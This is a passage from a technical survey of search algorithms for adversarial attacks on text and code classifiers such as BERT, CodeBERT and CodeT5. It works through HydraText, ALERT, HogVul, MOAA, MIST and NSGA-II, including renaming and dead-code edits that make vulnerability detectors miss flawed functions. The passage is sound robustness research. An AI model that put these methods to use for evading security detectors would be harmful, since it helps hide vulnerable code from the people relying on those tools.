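Every successful attack has f₁ fixed at 1, so all successes count as equally good at fooling the victim. Dominance then compares f₁ and f₂, and f₃ only breaks ties. Liu and colleagues demoted f₃ because it tends to fall as the number of replaced words rises, and because two objectives are easier to handle than three.

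With these rules, the set that HydraText keeps can contain at most one success. Any two successes have the same f₁, so HydraText keeps only the one with fewer replaced words. If they also tie on the number of replaced words, it keeps just one of them. A success has the highest f₁ in the set, so HydraText returns the candidate with the highest f₁, and nobody has to choose weights at the end.

HydraText starts from the unchanged text, which, by the argument above, never leaves the set. Keeping it can help the search. Suppose the set holds the original with f₁ = 0.10, a version with one replaced word at 0.35, one with two at 0.60, and a successful attack with four. Replacing one more word in the two-word version might produce a success with only three changes, which would displace the four-word one. Liu and colleagues argue that failures are a rich source of smaller attacks for this reason.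 Their argument also supports letting some failures survive in code attacks, provided they don't crowd out the successes.

The experiments support the design, at least for text. In 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and victim model, HydraText replaced a smaller share of the words than any of the four rival attacks that also used confidence scores. Against the language model BERT on long film reviews, it succeeded every time and replaced 3.74% of the words, while the closest rival succeeded 99.91% of the time and replaced 4.54%. However, HydraText needed about 1,320 queries per review, while a greedy attack called TextFooler reached a 99.25% success rate with about 220.

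Liu and colleagues also adapted HydraText to victim models that return only a label. Without a confidence score, f₁ is the number of replaced words for a failed attack and infinity for a successful one. The idea is that a text with more replaced words is probably closer to fooling the victim. Since f₁ now rewards replacements and f₂ penalises them, two failures with different numbers of replacements never dominate each other, and the search keeps trying random replacements until one works.

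GADe, the method compared with HydraText in this setting, treats success as a constraint. It starts with a heavily altered text that already fools the victim model and makes it more like the original, accepting only changes that keep the model fooled. HydraText had the higher success rate in all 15 comparisons, for example 93.88% against GADe's 89.06% when attacking BERT on short film reviews, but it used 19.5% more queries on average. The constraint may not explain the whole gap, because HydraText can also alter a text in more ways.

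HydraText's cap on f₁ would suit a robustness test that needs one small, natural example per program, but it would suit MOAA less well because Zhou and colleagues want a diverse set of examples. Without the cap, a successful example that leaves the victim model 5% confident in the correct label can stay on the front beside one that leaves it 40% confident with fewer edits. The first example, which misleads the victim more strongly, might be more useful against a second model.

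### How the objectives move together

Using three objectives is useful only if they measure different things. Zhou and colleagues plotted MOAA's scores against one another for three tasks and calculated the correlations. A correlation of −1 means that one score falls linearly as the other rises, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and 1 means that they rise together linearly.

| Task | Victim | Loss and name distance | Loss and modification rate | Name distance and modification rate |
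|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | CodeBERT | −0.38 | −0.53 | 0.58 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | −0.46 | −0.77 | 0.58 |
| | CodeT5 | −0.35 | −0.66 | 0.62 |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | −0.32 | −0.48 | 0.71 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | −0.14 | −0.19 | 0.72 |
| | CodeT5 | −0.55 | −0.62 | 0.74 |
| Authorship attribution | CodeBERT | −0.11 | −0.25 | 0.54 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | −0.07 | −0.16 | 0.52 |
| | CodeT5 | −0.07 | −0.28 | 0.70 |

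The columns follow the layout of the plots, but the appendix's text reverses two of the signs, giving a positive correlation between loss and "semantic similarity" and a negative one between "semantic similarity" and modification rate. Those signs would be right for a true similarity, because converting a distance into a similarity flips these two correlations and leaves the third unchanged. So the text probably follows the score's name, while the plots show the distance that MOAA minimises. The plotted signs also make more sense for a sum of distances, which should grow as the search renames more variables.

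Read this way, the table shows a conflict on defect detection, where candidates with lower loss tend to have more changed tokens. The conflict nearly disappears on authorship attribution, perhaps because the names programmers choose are such strong evidence of authorship that changing one or two of them produces most of the drop in loss.

Name distance and modification rate overlap considerably, as do HydraText's two measures of change. But even at the highest correlation, 0.74, one accounts for only about 55% of the variation in the other, which is some reason to keep both in MOAA.

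Zhou and colleagues take the correlations as support for a multi-objective search. The negative correlations are weaker evidence for this if the plotted candidates are those that survived selection. Selection by dominance removes candidates that are worse on every objective, so the survivors tend to show a trade-off even when the full set of possible rewrites has almost none. Scoring a random sample of legal rewrites before any selection would better test how far the objectives conflict.

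## Searching with a single objective: ALERT and other evolutionary attacks

ALERT (2022) is the best-known attack with a single objective, and later attacks such as MOAA use it as a baseline. It runs a quick greedy pass first and uses a genetic algorithm only if that fails.

### The importance score

ALERT first estimates how much the victim model relies on each variable. It replaces one occurrence of a name with a marker for an unknown word and queries the victim model with the result. Yang and colleagues define the importance score of the token at position i as the fall in confidence:

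ISᵢ = M(x)[y] − M(x₋ᵢ)[y]

Here x₋ᵢ is the program with that token hidden, and y is the correct label. A positive score means that seeing the name helps the model to answer correctly. Since a rename changes every occurrence of a variable, ALERT adds up the scores for all of them:

OIS(v) = Σ ISᵢ, over all positions i where v occurs

Suppose the victim model's confidence is 0.90. Hiding the only occurrence of `ptr` lowers it to 0.82, and hiding each of the three occurrences of `n` in turn lowers it to 0.86, 0.85 and 0.87. Summing the drops gives a score of 0.08 for `ptr` and 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.12 for `n`, so ALERT starts with `n`, even though hiding any single occurrence of `n` lowers the confidence less than hiding `ptr`.

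Yang and colleagues compare the score to the gradient in a white-box attack, since both indicate where a change is likely to have the most effect. The sum only approximates the effect of renaming a variable, though. When one occurrence of `n` is hidden, the other two remain in the model's input, so a variable that appears many times may get a low score even if renaming it would have a large effect.

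### The greedy pass

ALERT then goes through the variables in order of importance:

1. It tries every substitute for the current variable, with one query for each.
2. If a substitute changes the victim model's answer, ALERT returns that program and stops.
3. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that gives the lowest confidence and moves on to the next variable.

With five variables and 30 substitutes each, this takes at most 150 queries on top of those for the importance scores. Starting with the most important variable saves queries and tends to leave more of the original names unchanged.

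The greedy pass is limited because it never revisits a choice. In the published pseudocode, it also doesn't compare the best substitute with the variable's current name, so if every substitute raises the victim model's confidence, the pass still adopts the one that raises it least.

### The genetic stage

The genetic algorithm builds its starting population from the greedy pass's renamings, with one chromosome per variable. If the greedy pass ended with ⟨a:x, b:y, c:z⟩, the population starts with three chromosomes, each with just one of these renamings. The population size then stays constant.

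In each round, ALERT produces 64 children. It makes each child by crossover with probability 0.7 and otherwise by mutation, which gives about 45 crossovers and 19 mutations. The fittest parents and children survive, where fitness is again M(x)[y] − M(x′)[y]. The search runs for ten rounds or five times the number of variables, whichever is larger.

In this example with invented figures, the model chooses between two labels and its original confidence is 0.90. The greedy pass renamed a to x, lowering the confidence to 0.72, then b to y (0.66) and c to z (0.58). It failed because the confidence never fell below 0.5.

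| Candidate | Origin | Confidence | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨a:x, b:b, c:c⟩ | First seed | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| ⟨a:a, b:y, c:c⟩ | Second seed | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| ⟨a:a, b:b, c:z⟩ | Third seed | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| ⟨a:x, b:b, c:z⟩ | Crossover of the first and third seeds, cut after the first gene | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| ⟨a:w, b:b, c:z⟩ | Mutation of that child in the next round | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The last candidate fools the victim model. The greedy pass could not have found it, because the pass fixed `x` as the replacement for `a`, then `y` for `b`, before it reached `c`.

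In a function with one variable, the genetic stage can't add anything, since the greedy pass has already tried every substitute. In functions with more variables, it has much more to explore but also tests many more candidates. With five variables, it can run for up to 25 rounds and produce 1,600 children, compared with 150 candidates in the greedy pass. Only five of 69 candidates survive each of these rounds, so the population may soon consist of closely related candidates.

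### What the genetic stage adds

Yang and colleagues compared the greedy pass, the full attack and a version of MHM that uses ALERT's substitutes. All three choose from the same names, so the differences in their results come from the search.

| Victim | Task | MHM with ALERT's names | Greedy pass alone | Full ALERT | Gain from genetic stage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Defect detection | 35.66% | 49.42% | 53.62% | 4.20 |
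| | Clone detection | 20.05% | 23.20% | 27.79% | 4.59 |
| | Authorship attribution | 19.27% | 30.28% | 35.78% | 5.50 |
| GraphCodeBERT | Defect detection | 55.17% | 71.98% | 76.95% | 4.97 |
| | Clone detection | 3.42% | 6.75% | 7.96% | 1.21 |
| | Authorship attribution | 32.11% | 46.79% | 61.47% | 14.68 |

The genetic stage raised the average success rate from 34.30% to 39.06% on CodeBERT and from 42.17% to 48.79% on GraphCodeBERT. (The three greedy rates for GraphCodeBERT average 41.84%, not 42.17%, so the second gain is slightly larger than the published averages show.) The authorship attribution percentages all match whole numbers out of 109, so the biggest gain, 14.68 points on that task, is only 16 programs.

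Most of ALERT's success therefore comes from the greedy pass, and most of its cost comes from the genetic stage. The greedy pass made 82.57% fewer queries than MHM, and the full attack made 49.62% fewer. For every 100 queries by MHM, that is 17.43 for the greedy pass and 50.38 for full ALERT, and

50.38 / 17.43 ≈ 2.9

The full attack needs about 2.9 times as many queries as the greedy pass alone, so the genetic stage accounts for roughly two thirds of the total. Averaged over the six victims, each extra success from the genetic stage took about 12 times as many queries as a success from the greedy pass. This figure is rough because the savings are totals and the averages ignore differences in test set size. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the genetic stage, which runs only on programs where the greedy pass failed.

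Any search might have found these extra examples with the same number of queries. MHM's results are some evidence against this, since it made about twice as many queries as ALERT and succeeded less often on all six victim models. But MHM doesn't start from the greedy pass's best renamings. A fairer control, which Yang and colleagues did not test, would start from those renamings and then combine substitutes at random.

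### An evolution strategy with mutation only

Mercuri and colleagues dropped both the greedy pass and crossover. They used a (μ, λ) evolution strategy, in which the μ best candidates each produce λ/μ mutated copies, and the λ copies then replace their parents. The algorithm has to store the best candidate separately, whereas ALERT keeps a good parent in the population until a better candidate replaces it.

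Mercuri and colleagues attacked a convolutional network, an older kind of model that detects short local patterns in code. It was trained to recognise one class of memory error on VDISC, a collection of 1.27 million C and C++ functions. The fitness, which the search minimises, is the network's predicted probability that the function is vulnerable. A probability below 0.5 changes the network's answer, but they set a target of 0.1 so that the results would lie well inside the wrong class.

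They tested renaming with their large list of English words and with a short list of about 30 terms, many related to software security. They also tested two libraries of dead code, one harmless and one that would introduce a flaw if it ran. The table gives the success rates on 1,133 functions in the worst of three runs, and roughly how many generations the search took to reach its target.

| Edit | Success, mutation probability 0.01 | Success, mutation probability 0.25 | Generations at 0.01 | Generations at 0.25 |
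|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming, English words | 96.1% | 100% | 100 | 9 |
| Renaming, short list | 100% | 99.9% | 11 | 2 |
| Dead code, harmless | 90.0% | 99.5% | 65 | 13 |
| Dead code, flawed if run | 90.0% | 99.6% | 75 | 13 |

The mutation probability matters so much because the algorithm decides separately for each name whether to change it. With ten names and a probability of 0.01, a copy has a 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% chance of matching its parent exactly, so most queries are wasted. At a probability of 0.25, the chance is under 6%.

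These success rates are far higher than ALERT's, but they are weak evidence about which search is better. The victim is a different and older kind of model, and the attack doesn't require the new names to suit the code. Mercuri and colleagues argue that evolutionary pressure is more efficient than random sampling, but they report no random-search baseline. With the short list, the search reached its target in two generations, so evolution had very little time to act and random renaming would probably have worked about as well. Security-related terms were especially common in the successful attacks, which suggests that the network had learned to classify functions partly by their vocabulary.

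### HogVul and particle swarm search

*HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) combines renaming with structural rewrites to attack vulnerability detectors. It searches for names using particle swarm optimization, where each candidate, or particle, is a list of renamings much like ALERT's chromosome. In each round, a particle revises its own list rather than producing offspring, moving partly towards the best list it has had so far and partly towards the best list any particle has had.

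The pull on each name is called its velocity:

V′ = ωV + C₁(L − X) + C₂(G − X)

X is the particle's current choice, L is its own best and G is the swarm's best. The first term keeps some of the previous velocity. Over the run, ω falls from 1.5 to 0.6, C₁ falls from 1.3 to 0.6 and C₂ rises from 0.6 to 1.3, so particles explore on their own at first and later gather around the swarm's best. Because names can't change by degrees, the velocity becomes a probability of changing the name:

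P(change) = 1 / (1 + e^(−V′))

Yang, He and colleagues do not explain how to subtract one name from another. One workable rule counts the difference as 1 if the names differ and 0 if they match. Suppose a particle has renamed `copied` to `read_bytes`, which is also its own best choice, while the swarm's best uses `total_read`. If the previous velocity is zero, the chance that the name changes is about 65% at the start of the run (V′ = 0.6) and 79% at the end (V′ = 1.3).

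The swarm has 20 particles and runs for up to 20 rounds. Some particles start with the substitutes closest in meaning to the original names, and others with random ones. A mutation probability of 0.1 keeps some variety in the swarm.

After two rounds without progress, HogVul switches to structural rewrites, and it switches back if those stall. Each kind of search starts from the other's best candidate, so a useful rename is kept when the loop around it is rewritten. HogVul picks the type of rewrite at random in proportion to how often each structure occurs, but gives control flow 1.8 times the weight. In a function with two loops and four structures of another type, this raises the chance of choosing a loop from 33% to 47%.

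#### Is it a black-box attack?

HogVul decides where to apply a rewrite using what its paper calls a "masking-based gradient analysis". "Gradient" seems to be a loose name for a difference in confidence, and on that reading the attack is black-box. A real gradient would require the victim's weights, making the step white-box, but the pseudocode doesn't compute one. It masks tokens, passes the masked code to the victim model and computes an importance value for each position. The text describes the aim as finding places where a change would most reduce the model's confidence. This is very close to ALERT's importance score, and it needs only confidence values and some extra queries. The paper doesn't define the importance function, so only the code could show whether this reading is right.

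#### Results

Yang, He and colleagues attacked detectors built on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. The main comparison used three collections of C and C++ functions: Devign (from FFmpeg and QEMU), DiverseVul and BigVul. A fourth, D2A, supplied unfamiliar code from OpenSSL and NGINX. The baselines were ALERT and DIP, which inserts dead code.

Across the nine combinations of dataset and victim model, HogVul succeeded 87.5% of the time on average, compared with 61.1% for ALERT and 62.2% for DIP. The paper's headline figure of 26.05% is the average of its gains in percentage points, 26.37 over ALERT and 25.72 over DIP. The results table gives 25.27 for the gain over DIP, so the paper probably transposed two digits, and the average gain should be about 25.8 points. On D2A, HogVul's success rates were between 89.9% and 95.8%, also well ahead of both baselines.

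HogVul also needed fewer queries per program. With 30,000 queries on Devign, it attacked 436 programs and fooled the victim model on 88.18% of them, while ALERT attacked 76 and succeeded on 66.05%.

These are large margins, but HogVul can both rename variables and restructure code, while each baseline makes only one kind of edit. An appendix compares HogVul with newer attacks on Devign, where its lead mostly disappears. It beats the next best attack by 1.03 points on CodeT5 and 2.49 points on GraphCodeBERT. On CodeBERT it scores 87.79% (89.71% in the main table), below the 91.52% of SLODA, a 2025 attack that works on individual statements, although the text describes HogVul as consistently better. Some of the rivals' figures come from their original papers, so small differences mean little either way.

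In ablations, Yang, He and colleagues tested the starting method, the swarm search over names and the structural rewrites alone, in pairs and all together. Pairs did better than single parts, and the full system did best, with a 97.28% success rate against CodeT5 on Devign. They also varied the extra weight on control flow from 1 to 3, and a weight of 1.8 gave the highest success rate.

None of these tests replaces the swarm with a genetic algorithm while keeping everything else the same. To compare the swarm with MHM, greedy search and a genetic algorithm, the paper instead plots how the best candidates move and measures how varied the final population is. The swarm ended with the least variety, which the paper interprets as a sign of good convergence. A search can also converge on a poor answer, so this is weak evidence that particle swarms suit the problem better than genetic algorithms.

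### Genetic search against random search

*Challenging Machine Learning-based Clone Detectors via Semantic-preserving Code Transformations* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) compares several searches over the same 15 kinds of edit. Its genetic algorithm never queries the victim. The fitness function is the edit distance from the original program, on the theory that a clone detector will miss a copy that looks very different. Rewriting 52,000 programs took 0.88 hours with random edits, 4.33 hours with the genetic algorithm and 168 hours with reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the edits and rewards it for fooling a detector. Reinforcement learning produced the most effective clones, but it was also the only one of these methods that used a detector's output, so the experiment is probably better evidence about the value of feedback than about genetic search.

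*Searching for Quality* (Applis, Panichella and Marang, 2023) directly tests evolution with feedback by comparing a genetic algorithm with a random search, each limited to six hours. The victim model was code2vec, which suggests a name for a Java method by sampling paths through its syntax tree, the branching structure that a parser builds from code. Code2vec is older than CodeBERT and works quite differently.

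Most attacks look for one adversarial version of each program. Applis and colleagues wanted changes that worsen the model's results across many programs, because they thought a developer would learn little from a single failure. Their search appears to evolve one list of transformations and apply it to every item in a sample of 350 test items. There are seven transformations, including renaming a variable, adding an unused one and wrapping an expression in `if (true)`. Mutation usually adds transformations, but it sometimes removes one to keep the lists from filling up with useless edits. Evaluating a population of ten took between two and ten minutes, while crossover and mutation took under ten seconds, so searches that run for the same time use the model roughly equally.

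The model's F1 score, which measures how well the words in a suggested name match those in the real one, began at 0.50. After 14 generations, it had fallen to 0.40 under genetic search and 0.47 under random search. The gap was consistent over ten runs, and a randomly chosen genetic run had about a 99% chance of lowering F1 more than a run of random search. This is good evidence that selection helps, at least for this model and these edits.

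The successful edits were mostly structural. Wrapping code in `if (true)` adds six nodes to the syntax tree, and wrapping an expression in a function that returns it unchanged adds five. Both became common as the search went on, while renaming variables, which adds no nodes, became the rarest edit. Applis and colleagues attribute this to code2vec's reliance on paths through the tree. CodeBERT processes code as a sequence of tokens, so the same ranking of edits may not hold for it.

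Genetic search did not work for every goal. Applis and colleagues found that it did no better than random at lowering the model's mean reciprocal rank, which is high when the correct name is near the top of the model's list of suggestions. It also failed to find transformations that improved F1. In the runs that lowered F1, mean reciprocal rank even rose, from 0.56 to 0.68. Applis and colleagues think the changes pushed the model towards shorter names, which raised mean reciprocal rank but lowered F1. The same edits can therefore make a model look less robust or more accurate, depending on the metric.

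The failure most relevant to other attacks came when Applis and colleagues tried to limit the number of edits. The fall in F1 was almost proportional to the number of transformations, and they gave the two equal weight in a single fitness function. Suppose each edit lowers F1 by one point and adds a one-point penalty. Then five edits and fifteen edits both score zero, and selection can't favour either. In practice the fitness hardly changed and the search behaved much like a random one. *EaTVul* (2024), a genetic attack on vulnerability detectors, also combines success and the length of the inserted code in one fitness function, with a weight λ on length. A different weight would have given Applis and colleagues' search a direction, but with a proportional trade-off it would have favoured either as many edits as possible or as few as possible. They suggest multi-objective optimization instead,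 which could keep both the candidate with five edits and the one with fifteen.

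## Searching with several objectives: NSGA-II step by step

NSGA-II (nondominated sorting genetic algorithm II) compares candidates by Pareto dominance instead of adding their scores. *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) presents it as a general optimization method designed to fix three faults in an earlier version. The earlier version sorted candidates slowly, could lose good candidates between generations, and required users to choose a distance within which candidates counted as crowded.

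Crossover and mutation work much as they do in ALERT. What changes is how the algorithm decides which candidates survive. With a population of N, each generation goes as follows:

1. Merge the N parents and their N children into one pool.
2. Sort the pool into fronts. No candidate in the pool dominates a member of the first front. The second front is what would come first if the first front were absent, and so on.
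3. Fill the N places in the next population one front at a time.
4. If a front has more members than there are places left, keep those with the largest crowding distance, a measure of how far a candidate lies from its neighbours on the same front.
5. Breed N new children from the survivors.

Because parents compete with their children, a good candidate stays in the population until a better or less crowded one displaces it. To choose parents in the last step, the algorithm draws two candidates at random and takes the one from the better front. If both are on the same front, it takes the one with the larger crowding distance.

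### Sorting into fronts

The invented example below has a population of three. The parents are C, D and F, and their children are A, B and E. The victim model chooses between two labels, so a candidate fools it when the model's confidence in the correct label is below 0.5. Lower is better for all three scores.

| Candidate | Confidence | Name distance | Share of tokens changed | Candidates that dominate it | Front |
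|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.10 | none | 1 |
| B | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.12 | none | 1 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.05 | none | 1 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.11 | A, C | 2 |
| E | 0.20 | 2.6 | 0.20 | none | 1 |
| F | 0.35 | 1.7 | 0.14 | B | 2 |

NSGA-II compares the candidates in pairs and records how many others dominate each one and which others it dominates. A, B, C and E have a count of zero, so they form the first front. The algorithm then sets that front aside and lowers the counts of the candidates that its members dominate. D's count falls from 2 to 0 and F's from 1 to 0, which puts both in the second front. In a larger pool, the algorithm would repeat this step until every candidate had a front.

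With M objectives, this takes O(MN²) comparisons. The earlier NSGA needed O(MN³) in the worst case because it repeated the comparisons for each new front. With a population of 30, the pool holds 60 candidates, or 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs. If every candidate were in its own front, repeating the comparisons for each front would take 35,990 pair comparisons. Either number requires little computation compared with running a neural network on 30 new programs, so in attacks on code the queries matter far more than the sorting.

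### Crowding distance

The first front has four members, but the next population has only three places. To choose among them, NSGA-II sorts the front by each objective in turn. The candidates at the two ends of each list get an infinite distance. For any other candidate i, the distance is

d(i) = Σ [fₘ(next) − fₘ(previous)] / [fₘ(max) − fₘ(min)], over all objectives m

where "next" and "previous" are the candidate's neighbours in the list for objective m. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, take the maximum and minimum from the front itself, and so does this example.

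C has the lowest name distance and the smallest share of changed tokens, and E has the lowest confidence, so both have an infinite crowding distance and keep their places. The third place goes to either A or B.

| Objective | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | (0.48 − 0.30) / 0.28 = 0.643 | (0.45 − 0.20) / 0.28 = 0.893 |
| Name distance | (1.5 − 0.5) / 2.1 = 0.476 | (2.6 − 0.8) / 2.1 = 0.857 |
| Share of tokens changed | (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.15 = 0.467 | (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.15 = 0.667 |
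| Crowding distance | 1.59 | 2.42 |

B wins, so the next population is B, C and E. Dividing by the range makes the units irrelevant, which is useful when one score is a probability and another is a number of characters.

A also fools the victim, with smaller changes than B, and loses its place only because it is close to C. Crowding distance measures only spacing, which can lead to odd choices. If the population had five places instead of three, the whole first front would survive, and D and F would compete for the last place. In a front of two, both members are at the ends of every list, so both have an infinite distance, and the algorithm picks one at random even though F fools the victim and D does not.

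NSGA-II also calculates the crowding distances only once per generation. If two candidates lie close together, both may get low distances and be removed, leaving a gap that keeping one would have filled. Zheng and Doerr describe a later version that removes one candidate at a time and updates its neighbours' distances after each removal. These updates matter more in a real attack than in this small example, because NSGA-II has to remove up to 30 of the 60 candidates in the pool at once.

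### Why a third objective causes trouble

With two objectives, a candidate that is better than another on the same front on one score must be worse on the other. Sorting the front by one score therefore gives the reverse of sorting it by the other, so each candidate has the same neighbours in both lists. With three objectives, a candidate's neighbours in one list may have very different values on the other two scores.

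Zheng and Doerr give an example with four objectives and five candidates. Four candidates form two close pairs, and the fifth is far from all of them. Yet on every objective, the two members of one pair fall just on either side of the fifth candidate, so its crowding distance is only 8/101, or about 0.08. For each of the other candidates, every objective adds at least 0.98 to the crowding distance. The algorithm would therefore discard the isolated candidate first, although dropping one member of a pair would lose almost nothing.

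They also proved that this can make a search fail on OneMinMax, which is about as easy as a multi-objective problem can be. Its objectives count the zeros and ones in a bit string, and no string dominates another. With three or more objectives, NSGA-II keeps missing a fixed fraction of the Pareto front for an exponentially long time, even when the population is several times larger than the front. *Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem* (2024) extends the argument to a problem in which some candidates dominate others.

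MOAA and MIST both have three objectives, but the proof probably overstates the danger for them. It relies on scores that take few distinct values, so that most candidates tie with their neighbours, get a crowding distance of zero, and survive or disappear at random. The share of changed tokens does take few values in a short function, but the victim model's confidence rarely repeats exactly. An attack also needs only some good examples, while the proof concerns finding the whole front. Two of the three objectives, name distance and edit size, also overlap considerably, so the problem is closer to the easy two-objective case.

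Zheng and Doerr point out that what happens to the isolated candidate in the example can also happen with continuous scores. There are other ways to choose among the members of a crowded front. NSGA-III compares candidates with a set of reference points, and Zheng and Doerr cite a proof that it avoids the difficulty on their problem. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024) replaces the distance formula and keeps the rest of the algorithm.

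### How MOAA and MIST adapt the loop

NSGA-II works on any candidates that it can vary and score, so an attack on code has to define the edits. Plain NSGA-II would rename an identifier chosen at random. MOAA, the attack that Zhou and colleagues present in *Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization for Contextual Adversarial Example Generation*, extends NSGA-II by mutating important identifiers more often and using CodeT5 to supply the new names. MHM and ALERT both failed on the queue function from the defect data, but MOAA changed CodeBERT's prediction by renaming only the parameter `queue` to `p_list`.

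Yin and colleagues took MIST's population size, number of rounds and number of candidate names from MOAA, and added structural rewrites. MIST works as follows:

1. It mutates the original program 30 times to make the starting population.
2. It draws two parents at random and crosses their renamings at a random point, which gives two children. It does this 15 times.
3. It mutates each of the 30 children once, with equal chances of a renaming and a structural rewrite.
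4. It merges parents and children, and NSGA-II's sorting selects the best 30.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for five rounds per distinct identifier.

MIST differs from the searches above in two ways. First, it draws parents at random, without the tournament that Deb and colleagues use, so only the choice of survivors favors better candidates. Second, it mutates every child, whereas ALERT makes each child by either crossover or mutation. The victim model therefore scores a plain combination of two parents only if the mutation happens to change nothing. Mutation may also replace a useful name in a good combination before the victim model scores it.

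#### Choosing which identifier to rename

MIST uses an importance score like ALERT's, but hides all occurrences of a name at once instead of one at a time. This needs one query per identifier and is closer to renaming, which also changes every occurrence together.

Yin and colleagues then turn the scores into probabilities. With n identifiers, MIST chooses identifier i with probability

P(i) = ISᵢ / (IS₁ + IS₂ + … + ISₙ)

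An identifier with a score of 0.12 is thus three times as likely to change as one with a score of 0.04. This concentrates the search on the names that matter most. It also helps keep edits small, because renaming the same variable again replaces its new name without changing the rest of the program.

The formula fails when a score is negative, which happens when hiding a name makes the victim more confident in the correct answer. Scores of 0.12, 0.08 and −0.05 add up to 0.15 and give "probabilities" of 0.80, 0.53 and −0.33. If most of the scores are negative, the order can reverse. Scores of 0.02, −0.03 and −0.04 give −0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, so the least useful identifier gets the largest value. If the scores add up to zero, the result is undefined.

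Yin and colleagues give no rule for negative scores, so the result depends on the sampling code. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, raises an error if it receives a negative probability. Python's own `random.choices` checks only the total of the weights, not whether any are negative. Given the first set of scores in that order, it raises no error and picks the three identifiers 80%, 20% and 0% of the time. Setting negative scores to zero would give 60%, 40% and 0%.

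It is sensible to give every identifier a small minimum probability, since a name that seems unimportant by itself may matter in combination with another. The minimum also helps when the victim model is very confident. If a detector has 99.99% confidence in its answer, hiding any one name may change that confidence by only a few hundred-thousandths, so the probabilities would depend on differences too small to mean much.

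### The query budget

With a population of 30 and five rounds per identifier, a function with v identifiers needs 30 queries for the starting population and 30 for each of 5v rounds:

30 + 30 × 5v = 30 + 150v

For six identifiers this is 930 queries, plus seven for the importance scores (one for the original program and one for each identifier). Six identifiers with 40 substitutes each give about 4.75 billion combinations, so the search tests about one in five million of them.

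| Identifiers | Rounds | Queries, without importance scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 180 |
| 2 | 10 | 330 |
| 6 | 30 | 930 |
| 10 | 50 | 1,530 |
| 20 | 100 | 3,030 |

This assumes that MIST calculates the importance scores once and reuses them. Recalculating them for every candidate it renames would add about 3,250 queries to the total, because about half of the 930 mutations are renamings and each would need seven extra queries.

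Caching the scores of programs that the victim model has already scored reduces the total number of queries. Suppose the only structure MIST can rewrite in a function is one `for` loop, which it changes to a `while` loop with probability 0.3. Half of the starting mutations are structural, and 70% of those leave the loop unchanged. On average, 30 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 10.5 of the 30 starting candidates are then exact copies of the original, and the cache saves a query on each one.

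The published query counts for MOAA and MIST stop at the first adversarial example, so they don't show how many queries a whole run makes. MIST's pseudocode has no early exit. Someone who wants only one example could stop at the first success, but developing a set of trade-offs also takes the queries in later rounds. The averages also depend on program size. Against GraphCodeBERT on clone detection, MOAA averaged about 1,464 queries before its first success. With the settings above, a run can reach that many queries only if the code has ten or more identifiers.

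These budgets are small for NSGA-II. In their main comparison, Deb and colleagues gave it 25,000 evaluations per problem, about 27 times the 930 that a six-identifier function gets. NSGA-II spread its candidates more evenly than its two rivals on all nine test problems and came closer to the true Pareto front on seven. All nine problems had two objectives and formulas that took almost no time to evaluate. The results are therefore good evidence for the algorithm in general, but weaker evidence about how it performs with three objectives and only 930 evaluations.

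### How a run goes wrong

A poor run still returns a full population of candidates, possibly with none dominating another, so it can look successful from the output alone. The most useful numbers to log in each round for spotting common failures are the number of distinct programs, the number that fool the victim, the size of the first front, and the best value of each score.

Duplicates show up as a fall in the number of distinct programs. Two identical programs have identical scores, so neither dominates the other. When a front is too large, NSGA-II removes many copies, because a candidate with identical neighbours on both sides has a crowding distance of zero. But copies of an extreme candidate can survive. Suppose F in the worked example were an exact copy of E. Most sorting functions leave tied items in their original order, so E would come first in the list for confidence and F would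 come last in the list for name distance. Both would get an infinite crowding distance. The three places would then go to C, E and F, and the population would lose B, its best compromise. Comparing the programs' text before sorting and keeping one copy of each avoids this problem.

A front of harmless near-copies is harder to deal with. One cause is the unchanged program, which no candidate can dominate. It also comes at one end when candidates are sorted by name distance or edit size, so crowding distance helps keep it in the population. Slightly altered versions survive in the gaps beside it.

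This gets worse as the first front fills up. If the three scores were independent and random, about 12 of 60 candidates would be non-dominated, compared with about five for two scores. Selection then keeps those candidates and adds new ones in each round. Zheng and Doerr cite experiments by other researchers in which the non-dominated share of the population rose quickly to 100%. At that point every candidate has the same rank, and NSGA-II chooses survivors by spacing alone. A program that leaves the victim 85% confident in the correct answer may survive instead of one that fools it, because its scores are farther from those of its neighbors. In the log, the first front reaches 30 members after a few rounds while the number of successes stays low.

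Deb and colleagues' paper offers a possible remedy, a rule for problems where some candidates break a constraint. If an attack treats fooling the victim model as the constraint, every success dominates every failure, and failures rank by how close they come to fooling it, as in the rule Williams and Li used for images. But ordinary Pareto dominance applies among the successes, so the search keeps a set of trade-offs between the objectives.

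With two labels, the victim's confidence in the correct one shows how close a candidate is to fooling it. With more labels, as in authorship attribution, the gap between the victim's score for the correct label and its highest score for any other label is a better measure. Under this rule, the unchanged program is no longer protected once the search finds one success, and F always beats D in the five-place version of the example.

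Before the first success, however, it ranks candidates by confidence alone, so the search starts with a single objective and may make larger edits than it needs to. Once successes are common, it also quickly discards near-misses, some of which could have led to smaller edits.

Extreme candidates cause the opposite problem. The candidate that most lowers the victim's confidence always has an infinite crowding distance, so it stays when an overfull front is cut down, however strange its names are. In a front of 30 with three objectives, up to six candidates (20%) can hold an extreme value. If the search chooses parents by tournament, those six win every comparison with the other 24 and supply about 37% of the parents. MIST avoids this by choosing parents at random, so each extreme candidate is as likely to breed as any other.

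An extreme value can also distort the crowding distances of the other solutions. If E's name distance were 20 instead of 2.6, the range would grow from 2.1 to 19.5, and A's contribution from that objective would fall from 0.476 to 0.051. MOAA's plots show name distances of about 20, so this case is realistic.

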